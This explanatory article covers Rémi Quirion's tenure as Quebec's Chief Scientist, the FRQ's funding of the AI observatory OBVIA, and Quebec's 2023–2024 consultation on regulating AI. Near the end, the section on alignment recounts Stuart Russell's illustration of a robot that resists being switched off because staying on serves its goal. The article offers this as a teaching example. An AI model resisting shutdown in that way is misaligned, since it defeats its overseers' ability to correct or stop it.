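# Rémi Quirion on Quebec's science advice and public consultations on AI ethics

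## Rémi Quirion and the office of Chief Scientist of Québec

Rémi Quirion is a Canadian neuroscientist who served as the first Chief Scientist of Québec. The Chief Scientist advises the province's economy minister on research and heads the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the public body that funds academic research there. Quirion took office on 1 September 2011. Jérôme Dupras, an ecological economist, succeeded him on 15 June 2026, according to the office's website.

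Quirion's role bears on AI policy because of what the FRQ funded and whom he advised. Under him, the FRQ funded OBVIA, a Quebec-based international observatory on the societal effects of AI and digital technology. He also took part in the province's 2023–2024 public consultation on regulating AI, though Luc Sirois and a separate advisory body, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, led it. His influence came from his office, which has an unusual design, and he never had the power to write rules for AI.

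### Scientific career

Quirion earned a doctorate in pharmacology at the Université de Sherbrooke in 1980 and finished his postdoctoral training at the US National Institute of Mental Health in 1983, according to the University of Ottawa's profile *Rémi Quirion*. He then joined the psychiatry department at McGill University in Montreal and soon began building up the Douglas Hospital's research centre, which he later directed. The Canadian Medical Hall of Fame's *Rémi Quirion, PhD* describes the centre as Quebec's largest mental health research institute.

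He studied brain chemistry, especially neuropeptides, the small protein-like molecules that nerve cells use to signal to one another. At the Douglas, he helped work out what neuropeptide Y does in depression and memory, and how another neuropeptide contributes to pain and opioid tolerance. He also studied the role of the cholinergic system (the nerve cells that signal with acetylcholine) in Alzheimer's disease. He has more than 750 publications.

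By 2011 he also had management experience as a vice-dean of medicine at McGill and as the first scientific director of the Institute of Neurosciences, Mental Health and Addiction, part of the federal agency that funds health research. None of this experience was in computer science, and on AI he worked as a funder and adviser, relying on others for technical expertise.

### How the post came about

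A failed plan to merge Quebec's research funds shaped the office of chief scientist. In March 2010 the Quebec government announced that it would combine its three funds, which covered natural sciences and technology, health, and society and culture. Venne (2011) reported in *Quebec's research funds will remain autonomous* that the government partly backed down after researchers protested. The funds would share their administration but keep separate boards, all chaired by a new official, the chief scientist. Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science at the Université du Québec à Montréal, welcomed the change, arguing that three boards represented the disciplines better and made the funding more transparent.

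*Bill 130* (2011), published in the Gazette officielle du Québec, carried out a plan to reduce government spending by abolishing or restructuring public bodies. It created the post of chief scientist and also included provisions on forestry loans and a fund for horse racing. The same law abolished the Conseil de la science et de la technologie, an advisory council on science, and transferred its responsibilities to the minister.

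Reactions to the bill mostly concerned how much influence a minister should have over research funding. Acfas, the main association for French-language science in Canada, saw risks in the new funding structure and in the loss of the council. One of the principles it used to judge the bill was the independence of the bodies that distribute research money. University heads were more favourable. Daniel Zizian, who directed their association, told legislators that a chief scientist would bring cohesion and would speak to the government for researchers, University Affairs reported. But his association wanted to remove an article that let the minister give the funder directives on its general orientation.

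The law required the government to choose a chief scientist from at least three candidates approved by a selection committee, but it exempted the first holder of the office and any renewals. The law therefore never obliged Quirion to go through the selection process during his almost fifteen years in office. Dupras is the first chief scientist to whom the requirement applied.

### What the chief scientist can and cannot decide

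Under the 2011 law, the chief scientist advised one minister on "the development of research and science". That covers questions such as how much to spend on research and how to train scientists, but it does not obviously cover scientific advice to the government on floods, vaccines or algorithms. Under a second law, *Bill 44* (2024), published in the Gazette officielle du Québec, the chief scientist now also advises the other members of the cabinet on any scientific matter that could inform public policy.

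The new wording took effect on 1 June 2024, some months after the report from the consultation on regulating AI. When Quirion took part in that consultation, the statute did not explicitly require him to advise on such a question. He was working at the limits of his formal mandate, with the government's consent.

Even the wider mandate is purely advisory. The chief scientist must act "with the independence" that the functions require, but within a mandate that the minister sets. Nothing in the chapter on the office obliges a minister to seek, answer or follow the chief scientist's advice. The same law allows the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, a 13-member body that advises the minister on ethical questions in science and technology, to take up subjects on its own initiative and publish its opinions after giving the minister reasonable notice. The chapter on the chief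 scientist has no equivalent clause. On paper, the ethics of AI therefore falls more to the commission than to the chief scientist, and the commission has the clearer right to publish views that the minister may not welcome.

Over research money the chief scientist has more leverage, within limits. The FRQ works roughly as follows under the 2024 law:

- Each year it sends the minister a plan for approval, with separate amounts for administration, for each funding programme and for each of the three research sectors.
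- The plan must give the greatest weight to investigator-initiated research, meaning projects that researchers propose themselves.
- The minister approves the criteria for judging applications and the size of the grants.
- The FRQ may set up committees to assess the applications.

The chief scientist is chief executive of the Fonds de recherche du Québec and proposes its main strategic directions to the board. In practice, this gives the chief scientist considerable influence over which problems get their own programmes, but much less over who wins the grants. The Fonds put its investment in research for 2025–2026 at CAD 265.3 million, a large sum for a province.

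AI falls within the chief scientist's role through research that spans sectors. The 2011 law made the chief scientist responsible for coordinating such research, and a subject like the effect of algorithms on hospitals or schools doesn't fit well into any single fund. The Fonds de recherche du Québec's *The Chief Scientist of Québec* now lists AI and digital technology among the societal challenges that this research should address.

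### One person, two jobs

The chief scientist both advises the government and runs the research funder, partly for historical reasons. After the government gave up on a single board in 2011, a shared chair was its remaining way to hold the three funds together, and advising the minister came with the job. A better reason for combining the roles, drawn from Zizian's argument, is that someone who deals with every discipline is well placed to speak for researchers as a whole.

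Combining science advice with research funding has practical advantages. If nobody had studied a question, Quirion could propose a funding programme. A chief scientist with no grants to give can summarise existing research or call a meeting of experts, but can only report such a gap and ask someone else to fill it. Quirion also had a standing network to consult, since the FRQ's scientific committees and grant holders cover every field from engineering to law.

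But an adviser who controls no grants is freer in some respects. When a minister asks whether the province should spend more on research, the head of the research funder is an interested party. Researchers who think the chief scientist is wrong may hesitate to say so if they expect to apply to the FRQ next year. The minister who hears the advice also approves the FRQ's annual plan, which gives the chief scientist a reason to avoid a quarrel. Under the 2011 law, a chief scientist who held a private interest that conflicted with the funds' interests would lose the office, but that rule does not address the institutional conflict between advising the government and heading the FRQ.

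Who receives the advice also matters. Peter Gluckman, New Zealand's first chief science adviser, advised the prime minister directly from 2009 to 2018, according to the International Science Council. By law, Quirion advised the economy minister, whose portfolio gives research an economic slant from the start.

The Quebec arrangement was probably more useful for studying AI's effects on society, because much of the evidence did not exist in 2011 and someone had to pay for it. The case for the arrangement is weaker when a question is quick and contested, such as whether to regulate a particular product, because an adviser's distance from both ministers and grant holders then matters more.

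### From the first renewal to the handover

The cabinet renewed Quirion's term for five years in June 2016. A notice from the Chief Scientist of Québec listed the renewal along with new duties, including sitting on the expert panel that reviewed federal support for fundamental science and chairing an international committee assessing France's national research centre, the CNRS. He later received a third term.

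Over the same years, he extended science advice to local government. The 2023–2024 report by the Scientifique en chef du Québec lists a scientist in residence at the city of Laval, an external scientific council in Gatineau and a chief science adviser in the town of Sorel-Tracy. The FRQ also placed young researchers in provincial ministries and in Quebec's offices abroad.

The largest change came on 1 June 2024, when the government completed the merger it had abandoned thirteen years earlier and the three funds became one FRQ with one board. Quirion and the funds' scientific directors had submitted a brief on Bill 44 and appeared before the legislative committee that studied it, so he had a say in the changes to his own job.

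The law addressed some of the old objections. The FRQ must show the allocation to each sector separately and try to keep the proportions between them stable, which protects the humanities and social sciences from gradually losing their share of funding. Each sector has at least three members on the board, plus a student, and each has its own scientific director.

Before the law, Quirion chaired the boards of the three funds and managed their common resources, while a scientific director ran each fund. Under the law he became president and chief executive of the whole organisation, and the government appointed Daniel Coderre, a former head of the research funder Génome Québec, to chair its board. In his report, Quirion said the roles were split to comply with Quebec's law on the governance of state-owned enterprises. The Fonds de recherche du Québec (2026) therefore printed separate messages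 from the two men in its annual report for 2024–2025.

The split also fixed an awkward feature of the 2011 design. The chief scientist chaired each fund's board, and those boards had to evaluate the chief scientist and send the minister their recommendations before any renewal. Under the new law, a board with its own chair does the evaluation, but it reviews only how the chief scientist runs the FRQ, not the quality of the advice to government. The law let the chief executive exercise the board's powers until the first board existed, and the cabinet did not name its members until July 2024, so Quirion held both sets of powers alone for some weeks.

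Christine Fréchette became economy minister that September and, according to the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2026), took a strong interest in the merged FRQ's first strategic plan, for 2025–2028. Quirion left before the plan ended. On 2 May 2025, the Cabinet de la ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie announced in *Un apport remarquable à l'écosystème de recherche scientifique pendant quatorze ans* (2025) that he would leave in the autumn, at the end of his third term, but he stayed until June 2026.

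Fréchette said in that release that Quirion's advice had informed the government "à de nombreuses reprises" (on many occasions). This praise came from the minister he served, so it is weak evidence of how often the advice changed a decision. The list of achievements is more informative, covering the province's research and innovation strategy, the merger, sustainable development, science in French and science diplomacy. It omits AI, although Quirion's own report a year earlier had a full paragraph on it. The ministers who thanked him evidently saw AI as a small part of a broad job.

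Dupras came from the Université du Québec en Outaouais, where he held a research chair in ecological economics. He is also well known in Quebec as the bassist of the folk-rock band Les Cowboys Fringants. In a Canadian Press interview carried by CJME in September 2026, he said Quebec had an international reputation in AI, among other fields, but warned that its lead was not guaranteed. His organisation planned to brief the incoming government after the 5 October provincial election.

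### INGSA and Quirion's position today

Quirion's other main platform was the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), which links people who advise governments on science and trains newcomers. It has regional chapters, including those for Africa, Asia and Latin America, and a French-speaking division at Université Laval in Quebec City. Members elected him president in 2021, and he succeeded Gluckman, the founding chair, that September.

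The presidency gave him an audience outside Canada, particularly in French-speaking Africa. In December 2023, South Africa's science minister presented him with an award for helping to promote science advice in the global South.

INGSA's undated profile, *Prof Rémi Quirion*, describes him as the network's president, but it also says he chairs the boards of the three separate research funds, an arrangement that ended in June 2024. INGSA's *News & Events* page reports no successor. He may well still be president in December 2026, but this is an inference from the absence of news. His McGill affiliation is better documented, as the McGill Reporter's *McGill community well represented among new Ordre national du Québec appointees* described him in June 2026 as professor emeritus in the psychiatry department.

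## Public research money for AI and the study of its social effects

Quirion's work as a funder is easier to trace than his advice because grants have dates and amounts. The largest grants for studying AI's social effects went to OBVIA, the observatory that the FRQ set up in 2019 and still funds.

A research funder influences a field by choosing a subject to fund separately, setting the conditions for applying, selecting a team, and later renewing the grant or letting it end. The Fonds de recherche du Québec followed these steps with its 2022 call for proposals, *Observatory on Student Mental Health in Higher Education*. On a mandate from the higher education minister, the chief scientist and the three funds invited researchers to apply by 12 October, promised results in December and offered up to CAD 2.81 million over five years. Applicants had to propose an observatory on that subject,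 even if they thought a clinic or a large survey would do more good.

### How OBVIA began

OBVIA grew out of a debate already under way in Montreal. A forum on the socially responsible development of AI took place there in November 2017, and academics were drafting the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. More than 500 people and organisations took part in the three-month consultation on the text, according to the Declaration's website. The Declaration is voluntary, with no penalty for companies that ignore it.

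On 27 March 2018 the FRQ and the Université de Montréal held a workshop to plan an observatory. Nearly a hundred people came from all of Quebec's universities, government departments, civil society and the AI sector, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018). They discussed the observatory's mandate, governance and funding, and which sectors it should study first. The FRQ had therefore chosen the subject but was still working out the conditions, and many of the likely applicants attended the workshop.

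Quirion's stated reasons for the observatory were mostly about Quebec's position. He said the province stood out for its "ethical and social concern" about AI as well as for its research, and that the observatory would show Quebec's leadership in socially responsible development. He also said the workshop had confirmed the need for a body that involved "all social stakeholders". The organisers were more specific about the risks, mentioning employment, security, democracy and private life. Marie-Josée Hébert, a vice-rector at the Université de Montréal, hoped that bringing the humanities and AI research together would "instill confidence in the future". From the start, the observatory's backers wanted it both to study AI's harms and to reassure the public about AI.

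Quirion announced the launch of OBVIA, which is led by Université Laval and now links 23 universities and colleges. The FRQ and the economy ministry provided CAD 1.5 million a year for five years, according to the Ville de Montréal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, was one of the co-applicants.

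### The renewal and the work for governments

In October 2023 the FRQ renewed the grant for 2023–2028 and raised it to CAD 15 million, or CAD 3 million a year, double the original rate. The money was to support new interdisciplinary teams, young researchers, digital literacy and public participation in debates about AI, according to ULaval nouvelles' *L'OBVIA reçoit une subvention de 15M$ des Fonds de recherche du Québec* (2023). Quirion, Economy Minister Pierre Fitzgibbon and Chief Innovator Luc Sirois attended the event on 26 January 2024 at which Obvia, as the observatory now writes its name, presented its new programme.

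OBVIA also awards grants, so it makes some of the same choices as the FRQ on a smaller scale. Its *Appel à projets innovants* offered CAD 1 million for one round of projects, with up to CAD 125,000 per project for work lasting one to three years. It reserved part of the money for at least one early-career researcher and at least one college researcher. In 2025–2026, OBVIA awarded 13 scholarships to young researchers.

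Its most regular product for governments is an annual review of research on AI's societal effects. Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) covers seven areas:

- ethics, governance and democracy
- health
- industry and work
- the arts, media and cultural diversity
- education
- the environmental transition
- law and cybersecurity

Quirion was scheduled to open the launch of the first edition. OBVIA scheduled the launch of the 2026 edition for its conference for public bodies. One session at the conference dealt with "sovereign" AI in health care, meaning AI that a government or community can use without losing control of its data. Its speakers included a representative of the health commission for First Nations in Quebec and Labrador.

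OBVIA also advises the federal government. *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Saba and Langlois, 2025) sets out its submission, made on behalf of a network that by then had more than 290 researchers. OBVIA has clearly become a regular contributor to policy debates, but it is much less clear whether its reports changed any decisions, since a review of existing research rarely leads to one identifiable measure.

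Quirion stayed in touch with the observatory until near the end of his term. A travel record from the Fonds de recherche du Québec (2026) lists OBVIA's reflection day among the purposes of his trip to Bangalore and Geneva from 31 January to 6 February 2026. He also went to speak at a summit on open-access publishing.

### Research chairs and the FRQ's strategy

The FRQ also pays for AI research through IVADO, a consortium led by the Université de Montréal that connects universities with industry and government. In 2019 it funded three IVADO chairs on diversity and equity in data science, at CAD 500,000 each over five years. In September 2025 IVADO (2025) announced six more with the FRQ's support:

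| Holder | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Warut Khern-am-nuai | McGill | Economics and ethics of AI |
| Joé T. Martineau | HEC Montréal | Organisational ethics and AI governance |
| Ayla Rigouts-Terryn | Université de Montréal | Linguistics and AI, including languages with little data |
| Guillaume Dumas | Université de Montréal | Social interaction, AI and psychiatry |
| Amine Mhedhbi | Polytechnique Montréal | Systems for managing mixed kinds of data |
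| Marzia Angela Cremona | Université Laval | Statistical learning for biomedicine and social science |

Only the first two chairs are mainly about AI's social effects, and the backers of Martineau's chair had already announced it in December 2024. Quirion said the six chairs would strengthen Quebec's "leadership in responsible and ethical AI". He had made much the same case for an observatory in 2018.

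In its *Plan stratégique 2025-2028* (2025), the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ) treats the rise of AI as evidence of the value of basic research, meaning research with no particular application in view. It argues that Quebec should keep funding every discipline because nobody can predict which discoveries will matter. The FRQ also says the province must maintain its AI investments to remain a leader. These two aims conflict when money is short, because protecting AI spending leaves less for subjects whose importance nobody has noticed yet.

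In its plan, the FRQ warns fairly directly that AI can reproduce and amplify bias, that it makes true and false information harder to tell apart, and that laws lag behind the technology. It presents OBVIA as its response to the ethical problems of irresponsible AI. That is a lot to ask of one research network, which can describe gaps in the law but has no power to change it.

### Is CAD 3 million a year a lot?

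For a single network, OBVIA receives a good share of the FRQ's budget, given how many fields the FRQ covers, but its funding looks small compared with total public spending on AI.

Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, added up the public funding announced for AI in the province. *Sciences et dissonances*, a study of Canadian AI research from 2012 to 2023 by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues, gave a total for the Quebec government alone. The table lists OBVIA's grants alongside these totals and the FRQ's own.

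| OBVIA's grant | Total for comparison | What the total covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD 3 million a year | CAD 265.3 million | FRQ investment in research, 2025–2026 | 1.1% |
| CAD 3 million a year | CAD 334.5 million | FRQ awards, 2024–2025, including partners' money and overheads | 0.9% |
| CAD 7.5 million over five years | CAD 475 million | Quebec government investment in AI, 2017–2020 | 1.6% |
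| CAD 7.5 million over five years | CAD 960.3 million | Federal and provincial funding announced for AI in Quebec, 2016–2019 | 0.8% |

The larger of the two FRQ totals includes CAD 56.1 million from partners and CAD 17.5 million for the indirect costs of research, according to the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025). Without these amounts, it is CAD 260.9 million, which is closer to the 2025–2026 figure, so that figure probably excludes both.

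The AI totals are rougher because the CAD 960.3 million mixes grants with loans and an investment by the province's public pension manager, and the commitments run from one to seven years. The shares in the table also include only OBVIA, although social scientists who study AI can win ordinary FRQ grants and federal money.

These figures help in judging a claim made at a workshop that Quirion co-led on 27 June 2023, as part of the consultation on regulating AI. According to the workshop notes in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, one participant said the social sciences and humanities received a meagre 1% of the state's investment in AI. Nobody audited that figure, and the notes include no calculation. But the order of magnitude is plausible, at least for money that governments set aside for the purpose.

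The notes also record a participant's claim, made before the larger grant, that some of OBVIA's key researchers received only CAD 5,600 a year. Even now, if CAD 3 million were split equally among 290 researchers, each would get only about CAD 10,000 a year, before any spending on staff or events. OBVIA doesn't divide its money that way, and its project grants can be far larger. But a network of this size mostly coordinates people whose universities pay their salaries, and it can't fund much of their research time.

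The participants cared more about the length of funding than the amount. They wanted interdisciplinary research programmes to last three to seven years, with more tolerance for failure. OBVIA's funding is long enough by that standard, since its two grants together cover about nine years.

In September 2019 the pension manager and the Quebec government put about CAD 132 million into a single company, Element AI, which Bengio had co-founded. That is more than 17 times OBVIA's first grant. The company had no finished products at the time, and its owners agreed to sell it to an American firm in November 2020. Studying AI's social effects should cost less than building AI, because it needs fewer engineers and much less computing power, but the gap was still very large. On this evidence, the FRQ gave OBVIA a respectable budget by academic standards, but the province as a whole spent heavily on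 promoting AI and very little on studying its consequences.

### A close network

Colleret and Gingras worried more about who controlled the budget than about its size. They collected the names of people who sat on the boards of Quebec's main AI organisations or advised governments on AI, then mapped the links between them as of September 2019. Of the 88 people on the map, Bengio had direct links to 77. Pierre Boivin, an investment executive, co-chaired the committee that drew up Quebec's AI strategy while chairing the board of Mila, the Montreal AI institute. In 2018 his committee recommended CAD 80 million for Mila. Colleret and Gingras stressed that this broke no law but thought the committee behaved more like an interest group than an impartial panel.

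Their list of the committee's members does not include Quirion. They mention OBVIA only once, because its promotional brochure publicised a reception that Element AI held for politicians.

Chartier-Edwards and colleagues extended the criticism to the ethics bodies, arguing that OBVIA does not guard against hype or harm and that its publications make AI seem normal and inevitable. Lyse Langlois, OBVIA's executive director, had sat on the board of Forum IA Québec, which promotes the adoption of AI. She, Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, who also worked for Meta, had all belonged to the scientific team behind the Montréal Declaration. According to Chartier-Edwards and colleagues, most of that team stood to gain from the wide use of AI, and the public consultation left out important critics. They based the claim about the consultation on earlier work by Jonathan Roberge, who led their project, so the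 two studies are not independent.

These critics of the sector also objected to the term "responsible AI", which they found vague enough for almost anyone to adopt. Participants in the 2023 workshop, who came from inside the sector, similarly noted that nobody had precisely defined "responsible".

Obvia's stated purpose gives the critics some support. According to Obvia's *Our mission*, the FRQ founded it to encourage research on societal impacts, but also to support Quebec's AI sector and showcase Quebec research abroad. An observatory with those goals has a reason to avoid concluding that the sector should shrink.

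The overlap in roles continued after 2019. Quirion co-led the consultation's work on research investment with Luc Vinet, the head of IVADO, and Julien Billot, the head of Scale AI, a federally funded group that promotes AI in industry. All three ran organisations that distributed or received public money for AI. Vinet also took part in OBVIA's research, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023). The FRQ renewed OBVIA's grant during the consultation. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues referred sarcastically to a "(non)" competition when describing a recent increase in OBVIA's budget.

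The best reply is that Quebec's research funder also funds its critics. Gingras's research centre receives FRQ money as one of its strategic research groups. Roberge co-holds a Quebec research chair on AI and French-language digital technology, which the FRQ set up with the higher education ministry. The organisers of the 2023 consultation also consulted him on research investment. A funder that wanted only promotion would probably not have chosen these people. OBVIA's closeness to industry also has a practical defence, since researchers studying how companies use AI need those companies to talk to them.

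This reply works better for the FRQ than for OBVIA. Critics with their own grants can publish what they like, but they don't have OBVIA's staff or its access to ministers. The evidence from OBVIA's recent conduct is mixed. When Ottawa released its national AI strategy in June 2026, Obvia (2026) called it "balanced and coherent", and Tania Saba, its interim director, said she and her colleagues were enthusiastic. But OBVIA also publicised a separate consultation that civil society groups had started after concerns about how Ottawa consulted the public on the strategy.

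Some of the people on the 2019 map have since left their posts, though the institutions have changed less. By September 2025, Bengio was no longer IVADO's scientific director, and Aaron Courville held the position. Bengio's public position on AI has also changed. He promised a new industrial revolution in 2016 but was warning about AI's dangers in 2023, so his central place in the network is no longer good evidence that the network only promotes the technology.

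OBVIA's current grant ends in 2028, and the FRQ, under Quirion's successor, will decide what follows. An open competition, with some money reserved for researchers who have no ties to the AI industry, would address much of the criticism.

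## The 2023–2024 consultation on regulating AI

Quirion was most closely involved in AI regulation through the consultation that the Quebec government ordered in April 2023. He was one of its fifteen co-leads and worked on the theme of research funding and private investment. The proposals for a new law came mainly from another theme.

### The mandate and the people

In March 2023 Bengio and many other researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in the development of advanced AI. On 12 April AI experts met politicians from Quebec's parties, and on 27 April Fitzgibbon officially asked the Conseil de l'innovation to organise the consultation. The Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie's *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023) lists Quirion among the first four people due to lead discussion groups. Fitzgibbon said the government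 would decide on the next steps after the consultation, and he did not commit to a law.

Luc Sirois directed the work. The Conseil and the economy ministry chose six themes, and the Conseil recruited people from the AI sector and civil society to lead them:

| Theme | Co-leads |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI | Sophie Larivière-Mantha (Quebec's order of engineers), Anne-Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke) |
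| Investment in research and the private sector | Rémi Quirion (FRQ), Julien Billot (Scale AI), Luc Vinet (IVADO) |
| Use of AI by the state | Kathy Malas (a regional health authority), Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation), Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec) |
| Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (CIRANO), Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) |
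| Democracy, the environment, arts and culture | Lyse Langlois (OBVIA), Jocelyn Maclure (Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie), Sophie Fallaha (a Montreal centre of expertise on AI) |
| Quebec's role in international regulation | Valérie Pisano (Mila), Catherine Régis (Global Partnership on AI) |

According to the Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's *Rapport d’activités final* (2024), the co-leads helped choose the experts, ran the workshops with the Conseil and joined four working sessions on the recommendations. The Conseil settled the recommendations "de concert" (jointly) with the co-leads. Quirion therefore had some say in all of them, although two members of the Conseil's staff, Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy, were the final report's main authors.

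About 250 experts took part, and the Conseil held more than 25 meetings and workshops between May and October 2023. It then presented the preliminary recommendations at a public forum in Montreal on 2 November. Nearly 1,500 people registered, of whom about 250 came in person. The Conseil elsewhere says the forum brought together 1,500 people, but some of those who registered to attend online may not have watched.

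The forum opened with a fable that the organisers had generated with ChatGPT. In their prompt, they had assigned a fox to argue for leaving AI alone and an owl to argue for caution, and the moral favours the owl.

### What the public survey can show

Anyone could answer the Conseil's online questionnaire, which was open for 36 days from 8 June to 14 July 2023. The Conseil received 601 responses and kept 422, after removing duplicates, incomplete questionnaires and those without a proper name. The Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023) gives these results:

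- 68% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives within five years, and 21% expected a negative one.
- 52.4% wanted the government to identify potentially risky applications and regulate them according to the severity of the risk.
- Between 78% and 82% were comfortable with heavy use of AI in transport, energy and natural resources.
- Only 36% to 56% were comfortable with it in fields such as education, the media, the arts, immigration and justice.

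Employment made up 7% of the answers about AI's main risks, compared with 20% for the manipulation of public opinion. But when respondents could add a longer comment on one of the six themes, a fifth of the 365 comments were about employment. Many of these came from artists who feared that companies would use their work without consent and then replace them.

About 89% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 34% of the general population, and 82% considered themselves specialists, either in AI (29%) or in another field (53%). Artists responded in large numbers after SODEC, the province's cultural funding agency, publicised the call. Nobody responded from the Côte-Nord, a remote region in the northeast.

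The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec acknowledged that the sample did not reflect public opinion and said it had wanted ideas from well-informed people. By that standard the consultation worked, since respondents wrote almost 100,000 words. The percentages are much less useful, because people who work with AI are probably more optimistic about it than average, and the 68% figure is therefore likely too high for Quebec as a whole. The majority for risk-based regulation shows that interested professionals supported the idea, but it is weak evidence of what voters think.

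### Quirion's theme

Quirion, Billot and Vinet held a workshop on private investment on 9 June 2023 and another on research at the FRQ's Montreal office on 27 June. These dates come from the workshop notes, but the Conseil's activity report swaps them. The research group met again on 25 September and the private-sector group on 2 October.

Quirion opened the research workshop by recalling that Quebec's researchers had been pioneers in AI, notably through the Montréal Declaration. He also stressed the importance of the FRQ's creation of OBVIA. He chose to highlight an ethics text and an observatory rather than deep learning, for which Quebec is best known in AI.

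The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec attributed no other remarks to him in its notes and did not record who made which proposal. The ideas below came from workshops he co-led, and he may have disagreed with some of them.

The participants agreed on four aims for public investment in AI research:

- promote responsible innovation
- get researchers, companies and non-profit organisations to work together more
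- improve the accessibility, quality and security of data
- encourage partnerships between the public and private sectors

Their most practical proposal was to add responsibility criteria to research grants. Applicants would have to consider the environmental, economic, ethical, legal and societal effects of their projects, much as they already had to consider equity, diversity and inclusion. Some participants also wanted research centres to have advisers on responsible AI, with funding for the posts.

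This proposal needed only the minister's approval of the FRQ's new criteria, not a new law. But the participants did not say what the criteria should be, and they complained that researchers already faced too many administrative demands. If the application form had a new section, applicants could easily end up copying their answers from colleagues. The advisers would probably have done more good, though they would have cost more.

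One participant suggested an AI course for politicians, modelled on training that legislators had received on climate change. Others wanted to train journalists because they thought media coverage was often negative and could hurt innovation. The course for politicians is easier to defend, because legislators who vote on AI need to understand it. A course designed to make coverage more "balanced" could amount to public relations if the AI sector ran it.

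#### Where the participants disagreed

Much of Quebec's AI research is open, and Mila publishes the code of its algorithms. Some participants doubted that this was the best way for Quebec to profit from its public investment. A separate recommendation was for a provincial strategy on intellectual property and "strategic control" over AI technology in key fields. Its backers feared that Quebec would otherwise pay for research and then depend on foreign companies for the products. The seven people consulted on it were mostly lawyers and specialists in intellectual property, so their support for more protection is unsurprising, though they kept open source as an option.

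**Overregulation.** Some participants thought strict rules would give Quebec an advantage, because its researchers and companies would learn to build responsible AI before their competitors did. Others warned that too many rules would hold back creativity. The private-sector group wanted Quebec to be an international reference for AI standards, but also to follow its main partners' rules so that companies wouldn't leave. To do both, Quebec would have to apply its partners' rules unusually well.

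The private-sector group disagreed on whether government investment should target particular sectors. Some members favoured programmes for strategic industries such as health and aerospace, which they expected to bring a better return. Others wanted support across the whole economy, to build a broad base of companies that could use AI. Aerospace was strongly represented in the group, with members from Bombardier, Thales and the flight-simulator maker CAE. There were no members from unions or consumer groups.

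### *Prêt pour l'IA*

The Conseil gave the government its final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), in January 2024 and published it on 5 February. The report makes 12 main recommendations and 25 further ones. The first two are for a framework law on AI and an independent body to enforce it.

Under their proposal, the law would start with general principles based heavily on the Montréal Declaration, and later regulations would turn these into specific duties. Transparency was the principle with the broadest support. In law it could become a right to know when a company or public body is using an AI system to deal with you.

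The duties would depend on how risky a use of AI is:

| Level of risk | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban |
| High | Managing infrastructure | Binding requirements |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Minimum transparency |
| Minimal or none | A restaurant booking tool | No special controls |

This is close to the European Union's approach. It concentrates effort where the harm could be worst, but somebody has to assign each use to a level, which Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy admitted would be difficult.

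They made an exception for foundation models, large systems that developers can adapt to many tasks. These models have no single use, so they can't be classified by use. They suggested that caution might require specific rules for these systems "afin d'éviter une perte de contrôle" (to avoid a loss of control), but did not say how powerful a model would have to be before the rules applied. This is the biggest gap in the proposal, because general-purpose models now underlie so many AI products that the exception would cover much of the market.

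The regulator would inspect, certify, handle complaints, impose penalties and draft regulations. Its models were the Autorité des marchés financiers, which oversees Quebec's financial sector, and the Office des professions, which oversees the professional orders. Existing regulators would keep responsibility for their own fields, and the new body would coordinate them. An agency can update rules faster than a legislature, but it is less directly accountable to voters. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy therefore wanted public consultation on every draft regulation and suggested periodic reviews of the agency's powers.

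The other main recommendations aim to prepare Quebec for AI. They include updating labour law, teaching AI literacy from kindergarten to university, and building a database of cultural material in French and Indigenous languages. Another is to support an international AI research organisation, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would have a branch in Quebec.

### Research and the alignment problem

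The chapter on research is closest to Quirion's theme. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argued that current funding, though substantial, let Quebec's researchers tackle only a fraction of the problems. They recommended significant investment in AI research, especially in the social sciences and humanities, and particularly on safety, effects on society and the conditions for successful adoption. They cited new spending in the United States, the United Kingdom and France but gave no amount for Quebec, so a government could easily agree to the recommendation and it would be hard to check whether it had followed through.

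They distinguished two safety problems. One is misuse, such as criminals using AI to commit fraud or make biological weapons. The other is alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people really intend. They illustrated the alignment problem with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and turned his daughter to gold. They also used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because staying on is useful for almost any goal.

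They defined alignment in two ways. In the main text, a system should act on its designers' true intentions or preferences, but in the box about Midas, it should fit human rights, human needs and social values. A system could meet the first standard and fail the second if its designers wanted something harmful. This difference supports their argument for the social sciences, because better engineering cannot settle whose values an AI system should follow. They made a similar point by quoting a US government science council on the trade-offs between values such as fairness and privacy.

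Several ideas from Quirion's workshops reappear in the final list, sometimes in a broader form:

| Workshop proposal | Final recommendation |
|---|---|
| Responsibility criteria in research grants | Adopted, and extended to government tenders |
| AI course for politicians | Training for provincial and municipal decision-makers and regulators' staff |
| More support for the social sciences and humanities | Part of the main recommendation on research |
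| Closer contact between researchers and users of AI | Adopted as a further recommendation |
| A provincial strategy on intellectual property | No equivalent |
| Longer research programmes | No equivalent |

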